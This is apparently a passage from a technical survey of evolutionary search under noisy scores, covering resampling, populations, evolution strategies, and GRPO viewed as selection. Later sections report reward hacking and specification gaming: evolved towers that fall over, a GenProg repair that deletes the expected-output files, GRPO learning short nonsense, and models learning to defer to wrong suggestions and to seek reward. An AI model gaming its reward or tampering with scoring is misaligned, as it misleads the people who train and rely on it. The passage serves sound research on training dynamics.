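### More offspring per generation

The (1+λ) algorithm creates λ copies of the parent in each generation and compares the best-scoring one with the parent. About 37 percent of the copies have no mutation. If noise leaves even one of these unchanged, that copy receives the parent's true score, so the algorithm is unlikely to fall back to a much worse string.

If noise affects at most half of the evaluations, each copy has at least a 1/(2e), or 18 percent, chance of being both identical to the parent and correctly scored. The chance that none of the λ copies meets both conditions is then at most about 0.82^λ. This falls to 1/n when λ is about 3.42 log₂ n, which is 23 copies for n = 100. For populations of at least this size, and at most of order n, Sudholt proves that the running time is at most of order

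n² · exp(O(pn/λ))

The noise rate up to which polynomial running time is guaranteed rises from order (log n)/n² to order λ(log n)/n. An earlier result required 72 log n copies and a noise rate below 0.028/n.

The experimental results were even more favourable. With 100 bits, 8 copies per generation were enough to keep the search efficient when noise affected a quarter of the evaluations, and 16 were enough when it affected half. With a single copy at the higher noise rate, the best string found had only 30 leading ones on average, compared with 17 for the best of 100,000 random strings.

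### When resampling fails

Resampling averages out scatter but not bias, and the bias from prior noise can change the ranking. Suppose one-bit noise affects every evaluation of a 10-bit LeadingOnes string. The perfect string then scores anything from 0 to 9 with equal probability, for an average of 4.5. The string 1111111110 scores from 0 to 8 if the noise flips one of its ones, but 10 if it flips the zero. Its average is 4.6, so averaging many evaluations will make it look better than the perfect string.

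Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) prove in *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* that resampling first helps and then hurts in this case.

| Evaluations averaged for each score | Expected running time of the (1+1) algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exponential |
| (4/15)n⁴ log n | Polynomial |
| n⁵ or more | Exponential |

The imperfect string's false advantage is 1/n. With the middle number of evaluations, the averages are accurate enough to guide the search but vary enough that the algorithm occasionally accepts the perfect string. With n⁵ evaluations, the algorithm almost always rejects the perfect string. The example is extreme, because the averages rank these two strings correctly as long as noise affects less than n/(n + 1) of the evaluations, or 91 percent for n = 10.

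In another of their examples, no number of samples is enough. Evaluating a OneMax string with true score f returns either f or 2n − f, each half of the time. The average is n for every string, so resampling doesn't help the (1+1) algorithm find better strings, and the search is close to a random walk. A single evaluation does contain useful information, because the smaller of the two possible values is always the true one, but averaging discards it.

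Keeping a population of parents helps preserve the best string despite noise. Suppose the best string has 90 ones out of 100, and noise can change its score from 90 to 110. The others have true scores of 89 or less, so their noisy scores are either at most 89 or at least 111. If the algorithm discards the lowest score in each generation, it discards the best string only when every other string receives its false, high score. In a population of 20, this happens on average at most once in about 500,000 generations. Qian and colleagues prove that with 3 log n parents the expected running time is of order n(log n)³, while a population of constant size still takes exponential time.

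Resampling sometimes copes with noise better than a larger population does. On OneMax with very strong bell-shaped noise, the (1+1) algorithm runs in polynomial time with resampling, while an algorithm with a parent population and no resampling takes superpolynomial time. Qian and colleagues also construct a problem on which both a fixed number of samples and larger populations fail, but adapting the number of samples to each comparison works.

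### Evolving a probability distribution

Some algorithms evolve a probability for each bit instead of a set of candidates. The compact genetic algorithm draws two strings from these probabilities and compares their scores. Wherever the strings differ, it moves the probability by 1/K towards the bit in the winning string. One wrong comparison can make the (1+1) algorithm replace its only string with a worse one. In the compact genetic algorithm, a wrong comparison shifts each probability by at most 1/K, and later comparisons can reverse the shift. The user sets K higher when there is more noise.

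Roostapour and colleagues describe an algorithm as scaling gracefully if, for any noise level, some choice of settings keeps its running time polynomial. The compact genetic algorithm scales gracefully on OneMax with Gaussian noise, while a simple evolutionary algorithm with a parent population does not.

The univariate marginal distribution algorithm (UMDA) draws a population of bit strings from its probabilities and selects the best-scoring ones, often half. It then sets each bit's probability to the share of selected strings with a 1 in that position. This is similar to the comparison of 2,000 random strings, except that UMDA repeats the process with better strings each time.

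Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe (2023) collect proven upper bounds for OneMax in *Evolutionary and Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*. The table omits constants and applies these bounds to noise with variance n. For 100 bits, this means a standard deviation of 10, as in the first example.

| Method | Order of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Population with mutation only | More than n^4.5 |
| Compact genetic algorithm | More than n³ |
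| Fastest noise-free method, with resampling | n² |
| Paired crossover, which only recombines existing strings | n(log n)² |
| Voting, in which better-scoring strings vote on each bit | n log n |

These bounds are guarantees, so a method may be faster in practice. Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe therefore tested each algorithm with a fixed budget of evaluations, from 38,392 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1 to 93,638 when it was 10. Only UMDA and paired crossover coped reliably with the noise on OneMax and similar problems. Both also did well on harder tasks, such as packing the most valuable items into a knapsack, where UMDA did better. Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe knew of no running-time theorem for UMDA under posterior noise, so the evidence for it was experimental.

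*Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (2026) extends this kind of theory to searches in which an adaptive generative model proposes the candidates. It covers noisy scores, including some with heavy-tailed noise.

### Keeping an old score

Most theoretical work assumes that the algorithm re-evaluates the parent in each comparison, so that one lucky score can't protect a bad candidate for long. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2025) shows that re-evaluation can make the algorithm less robust to noise. The paper studies a (1+1) algorithm that stores each parent's first score and uses it until another candidate replaces that parent. On LeadingOnes with prior noise, this algorithm tolerates far higher noise rates than the version that re-evaluates.

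Suppose a string has 20 leading ones, a zero in position 21 and ones in positions 22 to 50. If noise flips the zero during evaluation, the algorithm stores a score of 50 instead of 20. It will then reject correctly scored strings with fewer than 50 leading ones. But a single mutation, in position 21, produces a string that actually has 50 leading ones. The false score delays the search until that mutation occurs, but doesn't cause it to lose progress.

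Re-evaluation corrects this mistake sooner but allows a worse one, because noise can make a good parent look bad and lead the algorithm to accept a copy that is actually worse. This happens often near the best string, where worse copies are common.

When noise and mutation both flip one bit at a time, the proof tracks how the algorithm makes errors and recovers from them. The noise rate is q.

1. While the stored score is correct, the next step makes it too high with probability at most q/n, because noise has to flip one particular bit. It becomes too low with probability at most q/n, because the mutation has to improve the string first.
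2. While the stored score is wrong, each step has at least a (1 − q)/n chance of leading to a correct one. The algorithm therefore needs at most n/(1 − q) steps on average to recover.
3. Errors thus add at most (2q/n) · n/(1 − q) = 2q/(1 − q) steps for every step taken with a correct score.

The expected running time, apart from a term that does not depend on n, is at most

(1 + q)n²/(1 − q)²

For any fixed q below 1, this is of order n², as it is without noise. At q = 0.5 the bound is 6n². If noise can flip several bits at once, the proof requires the noise to be weaker than the mutation. When mutation flips about 1.4 bits on average, the proof covers noise that flips an average of up to about 0.39 bits per evaluation.

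Antipov and Doerr ran both versions 128 times per setting, with a limit of 100n² steps. The results below are for strings of 512 bits.

| Average number of bits flipped by noise | With re-evaluation | Without re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| (log n)/n² | Always found the best string | Always found the best string |
| 1/n | Never found it, best score 59% of the maximum on average | Always found it, in about 0.86n² steps |
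| 1 | Best score below 10% of the maximum on average | Always found it |

The time of 0.86n² is the same as without noise. In the last row, noise affects about 63 percent of evaluations, well beyond what the theorem covers. Across all string lengths, only one run without re-evaluation missed the limit. Noise had hidden three wrong bits in its parent at the same time, and the run took over 9 million steps to find the best string.

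The researchers expect similar results on other problems, but the argument depends on the kind of noise. Under prior noise, a false score is always the true score of a nearby string, so the search can find a string that matches it. Posterior noise can produce a score that no string truly has, and the algorithm would then be stuck until another noisy evaluation happened to be high enough. Antipov and Doerr mention an ant colony algorithm, which builds routes step by step, that essentially cannot find shortest paths when travel times are random unless it re-evaluates its best route.

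### A problem where noise helps

Sudholt also gives an example in which an algorithm that gets stuck without noise succeeds with it. In the Hurdle problem, the score depends only on the number of zeros in the string, and the best string again has none. For a hurdle width of 4, the scores near the top are

| Zeros | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1 | −1.75 | −1.5 | −1.25 | 0 |

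A hill climber that flips exactly one bit per step stops at 4 zeros, because moving to 3 lowers the score. If it creates a string with 3 zeros and noise flips a 1 to a 0 during evaluation, the string appears to have 4 zeros. Its score then ties with the parent's, so the algorithm accepts it. After that, each change from a 0 to a 1 raises the score.

Sudholt proves that for hurdles of width w ≥ 2 log n and one-bit noise with probability p ≤ 1/(6n), the hill climber's expected running time is of order n²/(pw²) + n log n. Without noise, the hill climber usually never finishes, and the (1+1) algorithm, which can flip several bits at once, takes on the order of n^w steps. In experiments with 100 bits and hurdles of width 14, the hill climber was efficient when noise affected between 0.1 and 6 percent of evaluations, but its running time rose sharply from 12.5 percent upwards.

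Creating 8 copies per generation made the search fail in almost every run at noise rates where a single copy had been efficient. Extra copies stop the algorithm from accepting worse strings, which helps on LeadingOnes, but accepting a worse string is the only way over a hurdle. Noise made up for a poor choice of algorithm in this example, but it can't improve an algorithm that is already the best possible for its problem, since a programmer could build the same randomness into the algorithm.

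### Recognising the best candidate

In their running-time proofs, Sudholt and Qian et al. count the evaluations until the algorithm first creates the best string. In practice, the user doesn't know which string is best, and the algorithm may later discard it. Antipov and Doerr's bounds also require the algorithm to score the best string correctly.

Lucas, Liu and Pérez-Liébana (2017), in *Evaluating Noisy Optimisation Algorithms*, measured how much this matters. They gave two algorithms 500 evaluations per run and ran each configuration 10,000 times. The first problem was 10-bit OneMax with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. In the second, each of 1,024 game settings had its own probability of winning, from 0 to 1 in equal steps, and each evaluation returned only a win or a loss. The table gives the success rate at the best number of evaluations per score, with that number in brackets.

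| Problem and algorithm | Creating the best string counts | Only the final answer counts |
|---|---|---|
| OneMax, (1+1) | 85.6% (1) | 39.0% (5) |
| OneMax, hill climber | 97.4% (1) | 65.4% (7) |
| Game, (1+1) | 19.6% (1) | 1.0% (16) |
| Game, hill climber | 28.7% (1) | 1.1% (14) |

Resampling seems to waste evaluations if the algorithm only has to create the best string, but it becomes worthwhile when the algorithm has to return that string as its answer. The 1 percent success rates in the game understate the results, because the second-best setting still wins 99.9 percent of the time. The average quality of the final answer would be a fairer measure.

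*Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a search for ways to combine small language models into a system that writes programs. The evolutionary algorithm tested each design once per generation on 25 programming problems, so one lucky success raised its score by 4 percentage points. When the researchers retested designs and averaged five runs, scores fell by 5 to 7 percent across the main configurations. The design that scored best after retesting did not come from the search that had produced the highest score. The researchers recommend averaging three to five runs per design during the search, or making the language models' output deterministic.

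## What evolutionary search and reinforcement learning share under faulty rewards

Running-time theorists mostly study algorithms that search over strings of bits, but an evolutionary algorithm can also train a neural network. An evolution strategy changes the network's parameters at random, runs each changed network for an episode, and moves the parameters towards the changes that scored well. This update resembles the one in policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, so noise affects both in similar ways and a persistent error misleads both.

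### Perturbing parameters instead of actions

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train simulated robots and Atari players. Let θ be the network's parameters and F(θ) the total reward of an episode. At each step, the algorithm draws N vectors ε₁, …, ε_N of independent standard normal numbers, runs the network with parameters θ + σεᵢ for each of them, and makes the update

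θ ← θ + α · (1/(Nσ)) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

where α is the step size. In this section, σ is the size of the perturbation and s is the standard deviation of the noise in a score.

The update follows the gradient of the average score of the perturbed networks, E[F(θ + σε)]. Write z for the perturbed parameters θ + σε. Their probability density is proportional to exp(−|z − θ|²/(2σ²)), and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to θ is (z − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. The derivative of an average over random draws is the average of the score times this quantity, so

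∇E[F(θ + σε)] = E[F(θ + σε) ε/σ]

Suppose θ is a single parameter, currently 0, and F(θ) = −(θ − 3)², so the true slope is 6. With σ = 0.1, the perturbations ε = 1 and ε = −1 give scores of −8.41 and −9.61. The estimate from this pair is (−8.41 + 9.61)/(2 × 0.1) = 6.

A policy gradient uses the same identity, but the random draws are the actions:

∇E[R] = E[R Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here R is the episode's total reward and the sum runs over its steps. Computing the policy gradient requires the derivative of the network's output with respect to every parameter. The evolution strategy uses only the scores, so it also works when the network has no useful derivatives.

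The tradeoff is that evolutionary search needs more data. Salimans and colleagues used it to match the final scores of A3C, a standard policy-gradient method, on most Atari games, but it needed 3 to 10 times as much experience. Running on many computers at once makes up for the extra time this would take. With 1,440 parallel workers, the method trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under 10 minutes.

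### What noise in the score does

Suppose each score has an independent error ξᵢ with mean zero and variance s². The errors add (1/(Nσ)) Σ ξᵢεᵢ to the gradient estimate. This term averages to zero. In any one coordinate, each product ξᵢεᵢ has variance s², because εᵢ has variance 1 there, and N of them divided by Nσ have variance

N · s²/(N²σ²) = s²/(Nσ²)

The extra term is also uncorrelated with the rest of the estimate, so the noise adds exactly this much variance to each coordinate.

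With s = 1, σ = 0.1 and 100 networks per step, the added variance is 1. Lowering σ to 0.02 raises the added variance to 25, and bringing it back to 1 takes 2,500 networks per step. Larger perturbations make the differences between networks easier to detect, but they also average over a wider region of parameters.

An engineer could instead run each network m times and average the scores. This reduces the noise variance per score to s²/m, but the same N runs then cover only N/m networks. The noise therefore still adds s²/(Nσ²) to the variance of the estimate, and because the estimate uses fewer directions, the choice of directions adds more variance than before. It is better to use the runs on new networks, much as a large population worked better than resampling on OneMax.

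Salimans and colleagues evaluate perturbations in opposite pairs, ε and −ε, which removes the variance from the part of the score both networks share. This doesn't reduce the noise term, because the two errors are independent. They also replace the scores with their ranks before each update, so an extreme score counts no more than any other top score. Ranking limits the damage from heavy-tailed noise, but it also hides real differences in the size of scores. A change that usually loses 1 point and occasionally gains 1,000 may be worth making, but ranking would penalize it most of the time.

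### Long episodes

Salimans and colleagues argue that evolution strategies have an advantage over policy gradients when episodes are long. If the total reward depends only weakly on any single action, the variance of either method's gradient estimate is roughly the variance of the total reward times the variance of the log-probability term. For a policy gradient, that term is a sum over T actions, so its variance grows in proportion to T. For an evolution strategy, the term is ε/σ, and its variance is 1/σ² regardless of episode length. If each action contributes a variance of 1 and σ is 0.02, the evolution strategy has the lower variance once episodes exceed 2,500 steps.

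Noise at every step widens the gap between evolution strategies and policy gradients. If the errors in T rewards are independent, the noise in their total has variance proportional to T. The resulting variance in the evolution strategy's estimate also grows like T, but it grows like T² in a policy gradient that multiplies each of the T action terms by the whole return.

In practice, policy-gradient methods discount future rewards. If each action gets credit only for the discounted rewards that follow it, the variance of the noise attached to that action is bounded, at about 50 times that of a single reward when γ is 0.99. The total variance is then proportional to T again. But discounting gives the wrong gradient if actions have long-lasting effects, and a learned value function can add its own bias. The evolution strategy is most attractive when neither discounting nor a learned value function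 is acceptable.

### A preference for tolerant policies

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out that an evolution strategy maximises the average score of networks drawn from a distribution of fixed width around the parameters θ. It therefore doesn't look for the single best network, and a high score that disappears when the parameters change slightly contributes little to the average.

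If a peak is a bell curve in one parameter, with height h and width w, the average at its centre is h·w/√(w² + σ²). The table compares a high, narrow peak with a lower, wide one.

| Perturbation size σ | Height 1, width 0.01 | Height 0.8, width 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

With small perturbations the narrow peak has the higher average, and with larger ones the wide peak does.

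The cloud of perturbed parameters can score well even if its centre does not. In one of the paper's two-parameter test problems, fitness is highest on a ring around a hole where it is zero. With σ = 0.16, the evolution strategy settled with its centre in the hole, so using the unperturbed parameters would give the worst possible score. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the ring, like an ordinary gradient method.

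Lehman and colleagues found the same effect in a network of about 167,000 weights that controls a walking humanoid. Among networks that walked about equally well, those trained with the evolution strategy tolerated random weight changes much better than those trained with a genetic algorithm or with TRPO, a policy-gradient method. The genetic algorithm also mutates parameters, but it doesn't directly maximise the average reward over these mutations.

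A policy can tolerate changes to its weights without tolerating noise in its environment. A cleaning robot that drives to the hall whatever its sensors report may keep doing so after small changes to its weights, but it will fail as soon as someone closes the hall door. Salimans and colleagues found that in some Atari games, randomly perturbed networks tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen. They addressed this with a form of normalisation that made untrained networks more sensitive to small changes in the image. Their observation concerns the start of training and doesn't measure how trained players cope with noisy screens, but it gives no reason to expect the two kinds of robustness to go together.

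The reward for a tolerant policy may also be wrong. If the narrow peak in the table is an exploit that works only with precise behaviour, the preference for wide peaks helps the designers avoid it. If the wide peak is the false one, for example because almost any route into the shower gives the robot full reward, the same preference makes the exploit more likely.

### GRPO as selection

A policy-gradient method can also look like evolution if the population consists of answers instead of networks. Biologists describe selection among types with the replicator equation

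dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

where pᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. Types with above-average fitness spread, and the others decline.

Rad and colleagues describe GRPO in these terms, with the kinds of answer a model gives to a question as the types and the expected advantage of each kind as its fitness. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average score, f̄ is zero. Verifier errors make the fitness noisy, and the sign of J determines whether selection favours right or wrong answers.

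GRPO differs from the replicator equation in one respect that matters for noise. If u is the share of right answers, the two equations are

replicator: du/dt = u(1 − u)(f_right − f_wrong)

GRPO: du/dt = η u²(1 − u)²(f_right − f_wrong)

The additional factor of u(1 − u) appears because the model learns only from answers it writes, and it seldom writes a rare one. If the difference in fitness is constant, a type under the replicator equation takes about as long to double from 1 in 1,000 as from 1 in 100. Under GRPO, doubling from 1 in 1,000 takes about ten times as long as doubling from 1 in 100.

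False positives slow this early stage further, because they raise the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. According to the equation, raising the share of right answers from 0.1 to 1 percent takes about seven times as many steps when ρ+ is 0.1 as when the verifier makes no errors.

The same extra factor explains why one kind of right answer eventually crowds out the others. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between two equally fit types stays constant. But in Rad and colleagues' model, if two kinds of right answer have shares p₁ and p₂ and the same fitness f, the logarithm of p₁/p₂ changes at the rate ηf(p₁ − p₂). The more common kind gains because the policy produces it more often during training.

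### Traits that nobody selected

Selection also changes traits that it does not target. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the same happens to language models in training.

Let s(x, a) measure a trait of answer a to question x, such as whether the answer agrees with the user, and let ω(x, a) be the factor by which a training step changes the answer's probability. The average of the trait after the step is E[ωs], taken over answers from before the step. Since the probabilities still sum to 1, ω has an average of 1, and the change in the trait is

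ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

This is the Price equation, which the biologist George Price published in 1970. It has a second term if the trait of a given answer can change, as a measurement inside the network can. Lee Altenberg applied the equation to genetic algorithms in 1995.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Thirty percent of all answers are right and polite, and 10 percent are wrong and polite. A training step multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.2 and of every wrong one by 0.8. The share of polite answers then rises from 40 to 44 percent, although the verifier does not check for politeness.

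Soubki and colleagues tested this with a small Qwen model and multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt contained a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's choice was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right during training, then measured how strongly wrong suggestions influenced the model on 512 other questions.

| Training suggestions that were right | Influence of wrong suggestions after training |
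|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | Near zero |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | The model followed almost every one |

A model trained without suggestions also ended near zero. With four options, a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time carries no information, so the model gained nothing by following it. When suggestions were right 50 percent of the time, following them earned twice as much reward as guessing. The reward was accurate for every answer, so a designer could remove every verifier error and still get a model that defers to wrong advice.

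The Price equation accounted for the measured change to within 0.033 in each condition. That agreement confirms that a sample of answers is enough for a good estimate, but it isn't evidence for a theory of training, because the equation is an identity. Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them, because it needs the answer probabilities from both before and after the step. They suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, which requires a reliable way to score the trait.

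Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait spread. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing these pressures, and tests it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments. One of these is reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about what will earn reward and does that.

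Variety could have this effect because it reduces how often each narrow trick is reinforced. If 10,000 training steps are divided equally among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 1,000 steps of reinforcement, but with 1,000 environments it gets only 10. A strategy that works everywhere gets all 10,000 in both cases, so it can overtake the tricks even if it starts out much rarer. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on an earlier toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at first. The boundary between reward-seeking dominating and not dominating is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes.

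The same reasoning fits the finding that models learned to exploit a word that earned reward on every question but did not learn to exploit gaps in the tests for individual programming problems. A reward-seeking model would be even worse for the designers, because it could look for the particular gap in each set of tests.

### Errors that a larger population does not remove

Now suppose that the observed score of a network with parameters z is F(z) + c(z), where the error c is the same every time anyone evaluates that network. The expected update of an evolution strategy becomes

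∇E[F(θ + σε)] + ∇E[c(θ + σε)]

A constant error c has no effect, because its gradient is zero. Any other error pulls the parameters towards networks with inflated scores. The formula contains neither the population size N nor the number of times each network runs, so a larger population only makes the algorithm follow the wrong gradient more accurately.

The reversal argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem also applies to any evolutionary algorithm, whatever its population size or mutation rate, because it assumes only that the method responds to observed scores.

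Evolutionary algorithms were exploiting faulty scores long before language models did. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, describes Karl Sims's work in the 1990s on simulated creatures. Sims selected the creatures for speed because he wanted them to evolve ways of moving. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over at the start of the test. This is the same kind of error as in the boat race. The simulator measured speed correctly, but a high speed did not mean the creature could walk, and a tower would earn the same false score in every test. The remedy was to let each creature settle on the ground before measuring its speed.

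In another case from the collection, a program called GenProg evolved repairs for faulty software. The fitness function compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files, and the test then gave it and all its competitors a perfect score. The candidate had changed the scoring itself, a possibility that the corrupt reward model leaves out. Because all the scores were now equal, selection could no longer favor better repairs. A larger population would only have made it more likely that some candidate would delete the files.

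### Evolution strategies for language models

Salimans and colleagues argued that, for evolution strategies, the number of parameters matters less than the difficulty of the problem. For example, giving a linear model two copies of every input doubles the number of parameters without making the problem harder. Evolution strategies still seemed a poor fit for language models, because a few dozen random directions are a tiny sample of a space with billions of dimensions.

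Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tested an evolution strategy on Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies per step. It solved more puzzles than PPO or GRPO on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) makes much larger populations practical by restricting each perturbation to a compact form that takes little computation.

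Qiu and colleagues also report that their evolution strategy is less prone to reward hacking than GRPO. They trained a model to be concise, with a reward based only on the length of its answer compared with a short reference answer. Without a strong enough KL penalty, GRPO learned to write very short nonsense. The evolution strategy did not, even with no penalty. They suggest that a reward is harder to exploit when the method optimises a distribution of networks instead of a single one.

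Lehman and colleagues' result supports that explanation only for exploits that need precise parameters, and short nonsense does not seem to be one of them. A model that gives the same one-word reply to every question would probably keep doing so after a small change to its weights, which makes the exploit a wide peak. The evolution strategy may not have reached it, since 30 random directions per step explore slowly. If so, longer training or a larger population could bring the hacking back.

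There is little reason to expect either method to handle random verifier errors better, because the errors multiply the expected differences between the copies' scores by J, just as they do for the answers in GRPO. But the basic evolution strategy has no clipping, which Shao and colleagues believe is what lets some models improve on random rewards. If they are right, an evolution strategy should show no such gain.

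A stricter test of the claim about hacking would repeat the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues with an evolution strategy, using the checker that accepts any answer containing a programming word. If the evolution strategy reached the same observed reward as GRPO and its accuracy held up, slower progress could not explain the difference between the two methods.
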